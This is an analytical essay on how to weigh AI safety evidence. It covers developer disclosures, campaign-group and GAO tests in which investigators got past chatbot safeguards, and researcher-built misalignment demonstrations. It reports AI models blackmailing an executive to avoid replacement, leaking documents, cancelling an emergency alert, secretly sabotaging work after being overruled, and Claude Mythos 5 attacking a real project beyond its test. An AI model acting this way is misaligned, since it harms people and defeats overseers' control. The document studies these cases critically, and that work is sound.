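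METR's study is weaker evidence against the August report than it first appears. It describes October, whereas the report covered the period up to July. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that guess is right and the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.8 times its earlier level. The figures in Anthropic's private report are better evidence that the public wording was too reassuring.

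METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". As a result, readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list important evidence it could not discuss, but it said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment more than was ideal.

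Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. Brinsa, citing AP, reports that he also acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

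METR published an unwelcome verdict, so the redactions do not seem to have been meant to suppress one, though they may have affected how convincing it was. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot assume that all of it indicated faster progress.

Anthropic does not redact every outside review this heavily. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers changed some wording and improved their method but kept their conclusions. The lack of redactions fits Anthropic's explanation that it was protecting research secrets, though this review was also much lighter and drew only on the internal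 risk report.

Anthropic had already told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, it filed an amended prospectus stating that it had now met the threshold. The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it had not relied on observations of current models. The day before the filing, in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

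Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assessed only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus took in the progress Anthropic expected from later models. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic's November decision supports METR's view that the company was close to the threshold, but it does not settle whether the models had crossed it in July.

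### Findings that developers publish against their own interest

Developers also publish results that make them look worse. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in that report. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous content, which led it to revise an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. OpenAI disclosed six damaging incidents of its own in September 2026. It had also published the footnote in its 2024 biology trial that critics later used against it.

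These cases show that developers publish some bad results, and these disclosures are fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent its own failures. But they do not show what share of bad results developers publish. If one company published all six of its serious incidents and another published six of sixty, readers would see six from each. A company may also disclose an incident because outsiders were about to discover it or because the law requires it to, and still leave out a weak test score that nobody else knows about.

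### Good reasons for withholding detail

Developers have safety reasons for secrecy that the AAIMES Network accepts, such as keeping questions about weapons out of circulation. Some elicitation methods may also be commercially valuable, which would be another reason to keep them secret.

These reasons do not always justify withholding everything. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included results from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but no example question. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one question, with its most sensitive words removed, would help readers judge what the test measures, at little risk. For details that must stay secret, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent party and publish that party's statement. The developer can then still receive credit under STREAM.

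Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An outside reviewer who sees both versions can judge whether the missing passages would change a reader's conclusion. This arrangement works only if the reviewer can publish an unfavourable answer, as METR did in November 2026. It also gives reviewers a reason to stay on good terms with the company that grants them access.

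Commercial secrecy is the hardest reason to assess because it also serves the developer's interests. Anthropic's claim that disclosing its research methods could speed up competitors is plausible, and people who worry about rapid AI progress also have reason to want those methods kept private. But the same argument could justify withholding almost any evidence of how fast a company is progressing. A list of what the company removed, like METR's, at least lets readers see which conclusions rest on evidence they cannot examine.

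### What the law requires developers to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers of the most powerful models, when they release a new model, to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

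New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, places similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act relies more on disclosure to regulators than on publication. Developers of general-purpose models must record their evaluation results in technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. For models that pose a "systemic risk", they must also run evaluations that include adversarial testing, the act's term for red-teaming. The act does not require them to publish those results. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to publish summaries of their model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but they may remove sensitive commercial information.

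None of these laws requires a public list of every test that a developer ran.

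## Tests by campaign groups and public bodies

None of these laws covers tests by critics, and a campaign group can publish its worst findings without disclosing how many prompts it tried. Readers of outside tests therefore need to ask the same questions they would ask a developer: who chose the prompts, which product the testers used, what counted as harmful, who scored the replies, what the results were compared with, and whether the testers released all their results.

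### A test of ChatGPT with three invented teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, published *Fake Friend* in August 2025. The study describes two experiments on how ChatGPT treats vulnerable children. In the first, researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and held conversations of up to two hours about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, or drugs and alcohol, using a list of 20 prompts to guide each one. In the second, they sent the same 60 prompts to the model's API 20 times each and scored 638 of the 1,200 replies, or 53 per cent, as harmful.

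CCDH wrote the prompts before testing and published all 60, along with the model's name and the randomness setting, so others could repeat the test. Its researchers read every reply themselves. A second person checked the scoring, and a third helped settle disagreements.

Under the broad scoring rule, a reply was harmful if it "could result in injury or unsafe behavior", even if it carried a warning. PBS News noted that ChatGPT often shared helpful information too, such as a crisis hotline. Someone who thinks a warning makes some of these answers acceptable would get a lower figure from the same replies. The scorers also worked for the group making the case, and the method appendix gives no figure for how often they disagreed.

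The choice of prompts matters as much as the scoring. CCDH based its prompts on the known interests of vulnerable teenagers, and they range from requests no chatbot should grant a child to a question about the best foods for stress. Because they are not a sample of what teenagers ask, the 53 per cent figure does not measure how often teenagers' chats go wrong. A different mix of prompts would also have changed the figure. Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of the study, reports a rate of 66 per cent for the prompts on eating disorders, which implies about 47 per cent for the other two themes together.

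Counting prompts instead of replies makes little difference here. CCDH got at least one harmful reply to 36 of the 60 prompts, or 60 per cent. Those 36 prompts must have produced harmful replies about 89 per cent of the time, while the other 24 produced none in 20 tries each. This supports the group's claim that its results are reproducible, but it also means that repeating the prompts added little information about how ChatGPT would treat other prompts of the same kind. For estimating that, the 1,200 replies give about as much information as 80 independent ones, and the 95 per cent interval for the share of harmful replies runs from roughly 42 to 64 per cent.

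### What the API result shows about the app

The accounts in the first experiment were registered with OpenAI as belonging to a 13-year-old. The API has no such accounts, and only one of the 60 prompts mentions a 13-year-old. The 53 per cent figure therefore measures how the model answered an unidentified person, though much of the public discussion was about children.

CCDH found that the app did worse than the API, giving harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts, compared with 36. It suggests that hidden instructions in the app may make the model more compliant. However, the researchers tried again when the app refused, and earlier messages could have influenced later answers. The API had 20 chances to give a harmful answer to each prompt. These differences bias the comparison in opposite directions, so it can't show which is safer.

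The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) designed an audit that tests the API and the public chat window separately. It treats the difference between their results as the safety that the consumer product adds.

CCDH used the lower figure, from the API, as its headline rate. The app conversations are better evidence about children because they show what ChatGPT told users who had registered as 13. But they are less systematic, because researchers followed up ChatGPT's own suggestions when they thought this might produce new harmful content. The conversations therefore show that ChatGPT can produce harmful content, but not how often it does.

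### Two baselines for GPT-4o

Later in 2025, CCDH published *The Illusion of AI Safety*, which compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the model tested in the first study. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the group sent each model 120 prompts. The table shows the results alongside those of *Fake Friend*.

| Test | Model | Harmful replies | Replies that offered to continue |
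|---|---|---|---|
| *Fake Friend* | GPT-4o | 638 of 1,200 (53%) | At least 25% |
| Follow-up | GPT-4o | 52 of 120 (43%) | 9% |
| Follow-up | GPT-5 | 63 of 120 (53%) | 99% |

The 43 per cent comes from a new run of GPT-4o and does not replace the 53 per cent published earlier for that model. The two figures are easy to confuse. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), the notes of a briefing by the group, describes the questions as the same ones used in *Fake Friend* and gives 43 per cent as the old result. GPT-5's result was also 53 per cent, which is no change from the published figure for GPT-4o.

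Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two GPT-4o results if the 120 prompts were the original 60 sent twice. A repeat of the test should have produced about 64 harmful replies, and GPT-4o had answered each prompt so consistently that chance would rarely have changed that total by more than five or six. The actual total was 52. Offers to continue also became much rarer. In *Fake Friend*, 297 harmful replies included such an offer, so the rate across all 1,200 replies was at least 24.75%.

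Something else probably changed. *Fake Friend* used "chatgpt-4o-latest", a label that OpenAI moved from one version of the model to the next, so the second run may have tested a different version. The scoring rule or the prompts may also have changed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes another test, from September 2025, with a fuller definition of harm that covered instructions, encouragement, enabling information and anything that made the behaviour seem positive or normal.

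Running GPT-4o again was still the right decision, because two models are best compared at the same time, with the same prompts and scorers. The old 53 per cent would have been a worse baseline, even though it came from ten times as many replies. But the discrepancy shows that a change in the set-up can shift the harm rate by as much as the reported difference between the models.

That difference is uncertain. A standard test that treats the two sets of 120 replies as unrelated gives a p-value of about 0.15 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3 percentage points in GPT-5's favour to 22 against it. Comparing the models prompt by prompt could give a much clearer answer, but requires the individual results. The p-value would be about 0.001 if GPT-5 failed on every prompt that GPT-4o failed on, plus 11 more, but would stay above 0.1 if each model often failed where the other did not.

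Another study had a similar result to CCDH's. Intelligibberish's *Newer AI Models Are Becoming Less Safe, Not More* (2026) describes work by Ford, Van Doren and Dix, who used 726 prompts from 26 professional red-teamers and found that attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o. These prompts were deliberate attacks rather than a teenager's questions.

The increase in offers to continue, from 9 to 99 per cent, is far too large to be luck. It is harder to interpret, because an offer to continue is not always an offer of more harmful content. In one GPT-5 reply that CCDH published from its September test, the model offered to replace an extreme diet with a nutritious one.

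OpenAI and CCDH also disagree about what counts as a safe answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely could in cases where older models refused. Under CCDH's rule, a partial answer with a warning can count as a failure even though OpenAI might consider it a success. Quinn reports that CCDH considered the warnings a token gesture because they appeared beside the risky content.

According to Futurism, OpenAI replied that the study had tested the API, not the app, and predated changes the company made in early October. Both points limit what the study shows about ChatGPT after that date. But OpenAI's own evidence for the improvement needs the same scrutiny. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that its 3 October update cut responses that fell short of its "desired behavior" by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, and a percentage cut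 does not show how many bad replies remained. A 70 per cent cut could be a fall from 50 per cent to 15 or from 1 per cent to 0.3.

### Later tests of ChatGPT for children

CCDH returned to the subject in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41 per cent of replies to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82 per cent when testers used simple techniques to get past the safeguards. Publishing both figures helps readers, because a child who keeps trying faces a different risk from one who asks once. The fall from 53 to 41 per cent since *Fake Friend* is evidence of progress only if the prompts, product and scoring were the same.

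CCDH said that safeguards must not "fail even once". By that standard, any failure rate above zero is unacceptable, so the exact rate matters little to its argument. The rate may matter more in court. According to Newsroom America, CCDH said that *Fake Friend* was helping Oregon's case accusing OpenAI of endangering children and misleading parents. The recorded app conversations are more relevant to a claim about children than the 1,200 API replies.

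In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with alerts to parents about dangerous chats. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by a second campaign group, Youth AI Safety Institute, describes more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the launch. The institute rated the risk "unacceptable" and reported that its testers received no alerts about explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating across more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent. It also reported that some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, which suggests that it was not trying only to alarm readers.

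### Ten chatbots and simulated attackers

In March 2026, CCDH and the broadcaster CNN published *Killer Apps*, a study of whether chatbots would help a teenager plan violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the ten chatbots, which the researchers tested in November and December 2025 through accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports 18 scenarios and 720 replies, from accounts in the United States and Ireland. That makes 72 replies per chatbot, or four for each scenario. This time the testers used the products rather than the API, so the objection about the API does not apply.

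AI Productivity's *Study* reports that the chatbots gave practical help in 75.8 per cent of replies, refused directly in 18.9 per cent, and did neither in the rest. These figures are averages that give each chatbot equal weight, although far more people use ChatGPT than Replika, a companion app also in the study. They therefore do not estimate how often a typical user would get help.

The differences between chatbots are more informative. According to ASIS International, a security-industry association, Perplexity helped in every reply and Meta AI in 97 per cent, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude also discouraged the user in 76 per cent of replies. Every chatbot received the same scenarios, and the gap between Perplexity and Claude is too large to be due to chance, even if the four replies in each scenario are counted as one.

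CCDH's headline that eight of ten chatbots helped depends on setting the cut-off at half of replies. If CCDH had counted any chatbot that helped even once, the number would probably have been nine or ten, since the two that did best usually but not always refused. That rule would also have been defensible, so CCDH did not choose the cut-off that would have given the most alarming result.

OpenAI called the method "flawed and misleading", and Google objected that the researchers had tested an older model. That is a good reason not to apply the result to Google's current model. But if the Gemini app was running the older model in late 2025, the objection is a weaker reply to the claim that users could get such help then. Companies replace their models so often that almost any outside test will be out of date when it appears. Running the same scenarios on the new version would solve this problem.

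OpenAI's complaint has some basis, because some of what the study counted as help was locations and maps that anyone can find with a search engine. The 75.8 per cent figure therefore measures willingness to help someone who appears dangerous, not how much more dangerous the help made that person.

CCDH would answer that what matters is whether a chatbot is willing to help. The researchers put clues to the user's motives in the prompts, so a chatbot had grounds to refuse even ordinary information. According to the notes from Better Internet for Kids, the group also argues that Claude's refusals prove that effective safeguards are technically possible. This is the study's strongest argument, since a flaw in the scenarios would have affected all ten chatbots. It would be stronger with a set of similar but innocent questions, because a chatbot that refused every request for a map would get a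 perfect score in this study even though it would be of little use.

### The GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested whether people could use widely available chatbots to plan attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced feasible information for one of two scenarios, an explosive attack or an attack on the electrical grid, in less than 12 hours. In every case, safeguards responded but the investigators got past them.

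Several of the GAO's design choices limit selective reporting. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes that the GAO picked the four platforms by usage and assigned each to a scenario at random. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, describes a stopping rule under which each test would end when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. The investigators began with prewritten prompts from published sources, then improvised after these failed on all four platforms. They checked the results with outside experts, including a bomb squad commander, though the GAO acknowledged it could not verify every step.

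These tests show that investigators posing as ordinary subscribers could obtain such information from each of the four products in spring 2026. The GAO reported all four tests and had a stopping rule, so readers know that it did not select four successes from a larger number of attempts. Four successes in four tests suggest that success was not rare for testers like these, but with so few tests, a true success rate of just under half would still be consistent with the result.

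The tests support little beyond that. One result per platform is not enough to estimate how often a platform would fail. Readers also cannot rank the companies, because the GAO replaced their names with letters in its results and gave each platform only one scenario. The investigators were persistent professionals, so their success is weak evidence of what a less capable person would achieve.

The GAO also did not compare the platforms with ordinary search. It accepts that the information "wasn't new" but argues that the danger lies in speed, because the platforms assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. That may well be true, but testing it would require a second group of investigators to work on the same scenarios with only a search engine. OpenAI's 2024 biology trial had such a group, which is why people could debate the size of the effect.

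OpenAI and the GAO reported different but accurate results from the same log. Brinsa reports that OpenAI told the GAO in a letter that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT replies and found three, or 0.9 per cent, that fell short of its current policy. The GAO counted the whole exchange as one test, which ChatGPT failed. OpenAI judged each reply against its own rules, while the GAO asked whether someone could use the information as a whole. The GAO's unit is better for this risk because a person can assemble a dangerous plan from replies that are acceptable one by one. OpenAI's figure is more useful for measuring how often the model breaks OpenAI's rules.

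Shorter versions of the findings used stronger wording. The main text of the GAO's summary refers to "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor". The short version at the top of the same page refers to "verified, feasible attacks", although the GAO had carried out no attack and could not check every step. FedScoop's headline was *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) quotes Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the investigation, as saying that without action by Congress a major AI-assisted attack was a question of "when — not if". The tests cannot support such a forecast. The stronger phrases are more alarming than the evidence justifies. Anthropic's public wording on research speed also went beyond its evidence, in that case by being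 too reassuring.

### White hat bias

Critics who believe they are protecting children or preventing attacks may distort evidence without any financial motive. Cope and Allison (2010) used the term "white hat bias" for distorting research to serve ends that people think righteous. In obesity research, they examined how later papers cited two trials of cutting down on sugary drinks, both with mixed results. More than four in five of the papers citing one trial, and about two-thirds of those citing the other, overstated the evidence for a benefit. Cope and Allison also found signs that studies with weak or unwelcome results were missing from the published literature on sugary drinks and on breastfeeding as a protection against obesity.

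The citation count is good evidence of distortion, because anyone can compare a citation with the original trial. It is weaker evidence of motive, since authors also exaggerate when they copy one another or have read only the abstract. Cope and Allison disclosed funding from food and drink companies, which had an interest in this conclusion. The funding does not make the count wrong, but readers would want to know about a similar interest in a study by a campaign group.

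The AI cases do not establish white hat bias. The confusion over the 43 per cent figure and the stronger wording about the GAO's tests resemble what Cope and Allison found, but these are a few examples, not a systematic sample, and journalists simplify reassuring findings too. There is also some evidence against such a bias. CCDH led with the lower of its two rates for *Fake Friend*, and the GAO stated that every platform's safeguards had responded.

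Researchers could test for the bias using the original method. They would take a set of safety findings, some alarming and some reassuring, and count how often later reports, news stories and official documents overstate each kind. The set should include academic demonstrations, such as the studies of blackmail and scheming by AI models, and developers' findings, since people who believe their model will cure diseases also think they are serving a good cause.

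## Demonstrations of AI misbehaviour built by researchers

Campaign groups mostly test chatbots with requests a real user might make. Some safety researchers instead invent a situation and keep changing it until a model misbehaves, to study the behaviour before it appears in ordinary use. Critics object that such results show more about the researchers' persistence than about the models.

### The blackmail experiment

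The best-known example comes from a developer, Anthropic. *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 models, all now old, including Anthropic's own and others from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that monitored email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge and could send messages without approval. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace Alex that day and was having an affair. The researchers did not instruct the model to threaten him. They ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted the runs in which the model used the affair to try to stop its replacement. Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did most of the scoring.

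In the main version, the model faced replacement and had the goal of promoting American interests, which the company was abandoning. A second version kept the replacement but removed the conflict over goals. In the control version, the model could still learn about the affair but faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals. The table gives blackmail rates for six of the models.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only | Neither |
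|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The control condition is the strongest part of the study. None of the 16 models blackmailed anyone in it, so discovering a secret was not enough to cause the behaviour. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80 per cent to zero, which shows how much a rate can depend on one feature of the story.

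In another scenario, the models could leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared their assigned goal. All 16 did so, at rates from 4 to 100 per cent, although they faced no threat of replacement. A third scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", let the model cause the executive's death by cancelling an emergency alert, and most of the ten models reported did so at least once. The researchers left out models that cancelled the alert more than 1 per cent of the time when they had no motive to, because they had probably misunderstood the situation.

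Anthropic published the main objections to its own study. It had written the scenarios so that harm seemed to be the model's only way to reach its goal, whereas a real workplace would usually offer other options. It had also put the important facts close together, which may have encouraged the models to use them. It knew of no such behaviour in real use. Fortune (2025) reported some of these caveats within days and described an earlier version of the experiment as "highly engineered".

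The presentation was more alarming than the full results. The first chart in Anthropic's post shows five models with blackmail rates between 79 and 96 per cent, averaging 86. A later chart shows all 16 models, with rates from 0 to 96 per cent, averaging 62. Anthropic disclosed the lower figures, and the caption of the first chart refers readers to the second. But anyone who looked only at the first chart would have thought that every leading model nearly always resorted to blackmail.

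### Hundreds of prompts

The researchers developed the scenarios on two of Anthropic's own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, repeatedly changing the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely. Aengus Lynch, one of the study's authors, wrote on social media that he was shocked by how well the prompts worked on other companies' models "after iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". According to a longer quotation in the forum discussion *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, he added that getting models to blackmail "wasn't trivial". The team had to make the chief executive unreachable, have employees try and fail to change the plan, and set a deadline.

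In 2026 David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, used the same history to criticise the researchers. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes him as saying they had to revise the prompt "over 200 times" to get a "headline-grabbing result". He said blackmail was the only logical outcome of the set-up, and that the model was following a form of instruction rather than scheming.

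Sacks was right that the researchers had engineered the scenario, but they had said so themselves. His explanation of the behaviour is less convincing. When Anthropic added an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 37 of 100 runs, down from 96. It also did so in 86 of 100 runs when it had no assigned goal. The prompts asked the models to deliberate about what to do next, and the story pointed them towards one answer, so "instruction" may be a fair word for the pressure of the whole scenario, but it does not accurately describe what the prompts told the models to do.

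His suggestion that Anthropic wanted a striking result has some support. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". This is one employee's account of the purpose. It explains why the researchers might choose blackmail over a duller failure, but it does not make the transcripts less genuine.

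The case also shows why readers cannot tell which way a result is biased from who published it. Anthropic, a developer, reported that its own leading model tied for the highest blackmail rate. That finding could put off customers, but it could also strengthen the company's reputation for candour and win support for policies it favours.

### What a search for prompts can establish

Researchers who defend contrived tests argue that the tests are meant to show whether a behaviour is possible and under which conditions it appears. Developers can then work on the problem before they give AI agents more power. Anthropic described its study as an early warning.

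That defence works if the claim is only that the behaviour can occur, because one example proves this however many earlier prompts failed. The search for a working prompt doesn't invalidate the comparison with the control condition either, because all the versions came from the same basic story. In that story, threats and conflicting goals led to blackmail, and removing both eliminated it.

A demonstration selected from many attempts cannot show how often a model misbehaves. The 95 per cent confidence interval for blackmail in 96 of 100 runs is about 90 to 98 per cent, but it covers only the randomness in the model's replies to one prompt. Suppose researchers tried 200 different situations, and a model used blackmail 96 per cent of the time in one and never in the other 199. The average across all 200 would be about 0.5 per cent. Even that figure would describe only the researchers' list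 of situations, which may be nothing like the work that companies give to AI agents.

The number of prompts a team discarded helps show how hard the behaviour was to produce. But "hundreds of prompts" can't be used as the denominator for how often the behaviour occurs, because each prompt built on the last and the team was trying to make the behaviour more frequent. Readers would need a record of the pilot prompts and their results, which a preregistration can require.

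The nine models from other companies had an average blackmail rate of 58 per cent, and six of them had rates of 67 per cent or more. Because these models played no part in the search, their results answer the objection that the team had merely found a prompt that exploited a quirk of two Claude models. The method resembles tuning prompts on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. Lynch's remark that the prompts worked on every other leading model was slightly overstated, because Llama 4 Maverick did not resort to blackmail until the researchers added to its prompt, and then did so 12 per cent of the time.

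The additional models were tested on the same scenario, so their results support the claim that this scenario leads many models to blackmail, but add little to the claim that many scenarios would. If the plot makes blackmail the obvious next step, models that have learned from similar text may all take it. The results also cannot be used to rank companies, because Anthropic searched for scenarios that worked on Claude and did not look for ones that worked only on its rivals' models.

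To find out whether the models were merely playing along with a test, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. The model blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. Anthropic suggested that its main figures might therefore be too low. The result is hard to interpret, however, because the model sorted the runs itself, and whatever led it to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely. Adding the instruction also cut the overall blackmail rate from at least 86 per cent to between 16 and 30 per cent, which is further evidence that a few lines of text can change the rate substantially.

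### Lessons from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticised more broadly how researchers study "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with people's intentions. Its twelve authors all worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They compared the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

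The most famous of those apes, a chimpanzee called Washoe, learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers and others collected such moments without counting how often apes produced meaningless combinations. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who began as an enthusiast, then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" repeatedly asked for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

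Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research relies too much on anecdotes. Their main example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, and lied to the worker about being blind. OpenAI, the model's developer, published the story in GPT-4's system card. Journalists and academics who repeat it often make it more alarming by leaving out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and had to operate the website because the model could not browse. Without the full transcript, outsiders cannot tell how much the researcher prompted the lie.

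Summerfield and colleagues also object that many studies lack a clear hypothesis or a suitable control. One study reported that AI models often cheated at chess against a powerful program. It counted unexpected moves as "hacks" because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but an unexpected move may just be a bad one. This definition matters less for OpenAI's o3 model, which tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74 per cent of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept the claim about that model. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and warned governments when the models did so, although this could just show that models follow instructions.

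Critics also argue that researchers have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, so a sinister story can make an ordinary result look dangerous. Nobody will worry if a model is told to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and wavers between them. But if it wavers between finishing a task and obeying a request to shut down, researchers may report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues apply the same argument to the blackmail study, which they think shows that models can behave unethically but reveals little about how readily they would do so in a less contrived situation.

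Finally, Summerfield and colleagues criticise language that credits models with human intentions. For example, a paper by Järviniemi and Hubinger reported "spontaneous deception" by a model acting as a company's assistant. The model had followed an instruction to write positive comments about the company and had not mentioned this when an auditor asked about unethical requests. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model may not have classed the request as unethical.

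The blackmail study had a control condition, reported rates and released its code, so it does not rest on anecdote. The objections about theory and language are stronger, because the control shows that threats and conflicting goals affect the model's behaviour, but not whether the model was pursuing an aim of its own or continuing a story. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that not every criticism applies to every paper. But they support their case with examples and do not count how many studies have each fault, so their own evidence is also partly anecdotal.

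### Replies and later practice

Some of the researchers had already limited their claims. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study in which a model hid insider trading from its manager. The researchers who ran it called the result an existence proof and declined to estimate how likely the behaviour was in practice. In such cases, critics mainly object to how later readers used the finding.

Summerfield and colleagues also answer objections they expect from the field. One is that anecdotes are enough when the worst case is a catastrophe. They reply that the size of a danger should not change anyone's assessment of the evidence for it. A government can still take precautions based on weak evidence while describing it as weak. They concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect. AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, become more capable every few months, so a study with every possible control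 might appear too late to be useful.

Lynch's next study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), adopted several of the practices the critics wanted. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model, gave confidence intervals and published the transcripts. They also warn that they searched for failures and tailored scenarios to particular models, so their rates are rough and cannot be used to rank models. In one scenario, a model at a fictional AI laboratory had objected to an experiment that its colleagues decided to run anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs, or 55 per cent (confidence interval about 34 to 74 per cent). One other model did so once, and the remaining ten never did.

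The team had developed this scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In 20 runs, Claude interfered openly eight times but never altered the work secretly, so tuning a scenario on a model does not guarantee the result researchers are looking for. With so few runs, however, Claude's true rate of secret changes could be as high as about 14 per cent.

Lynch and colleagues also describe a real case that bears on Sacks's remark that nobody had seen such behaviour outside the laboratory. After a volunteer rejected code from an AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This was coercion but not blackmail, and one case is not enough to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

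### The replay of a real incident

A more serious case occurred in a test that was not designed to cause misbehaviour. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing models' hacking skills, with internet access on and some safeguards off, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across several models, or 8 per cent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts them in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21 per cent, which is the more useful figure for judging that model.

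During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. UK AISI therefore investigated whether better information would have stopped the model. It announced the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported them in full in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Järviniemi also co-wrote the paper on "spontaneous deception" that Summerfield and colleagues had criticised.

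The researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and restarted the task from that point, in a simulation with no internet access. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications to the summary, such as evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

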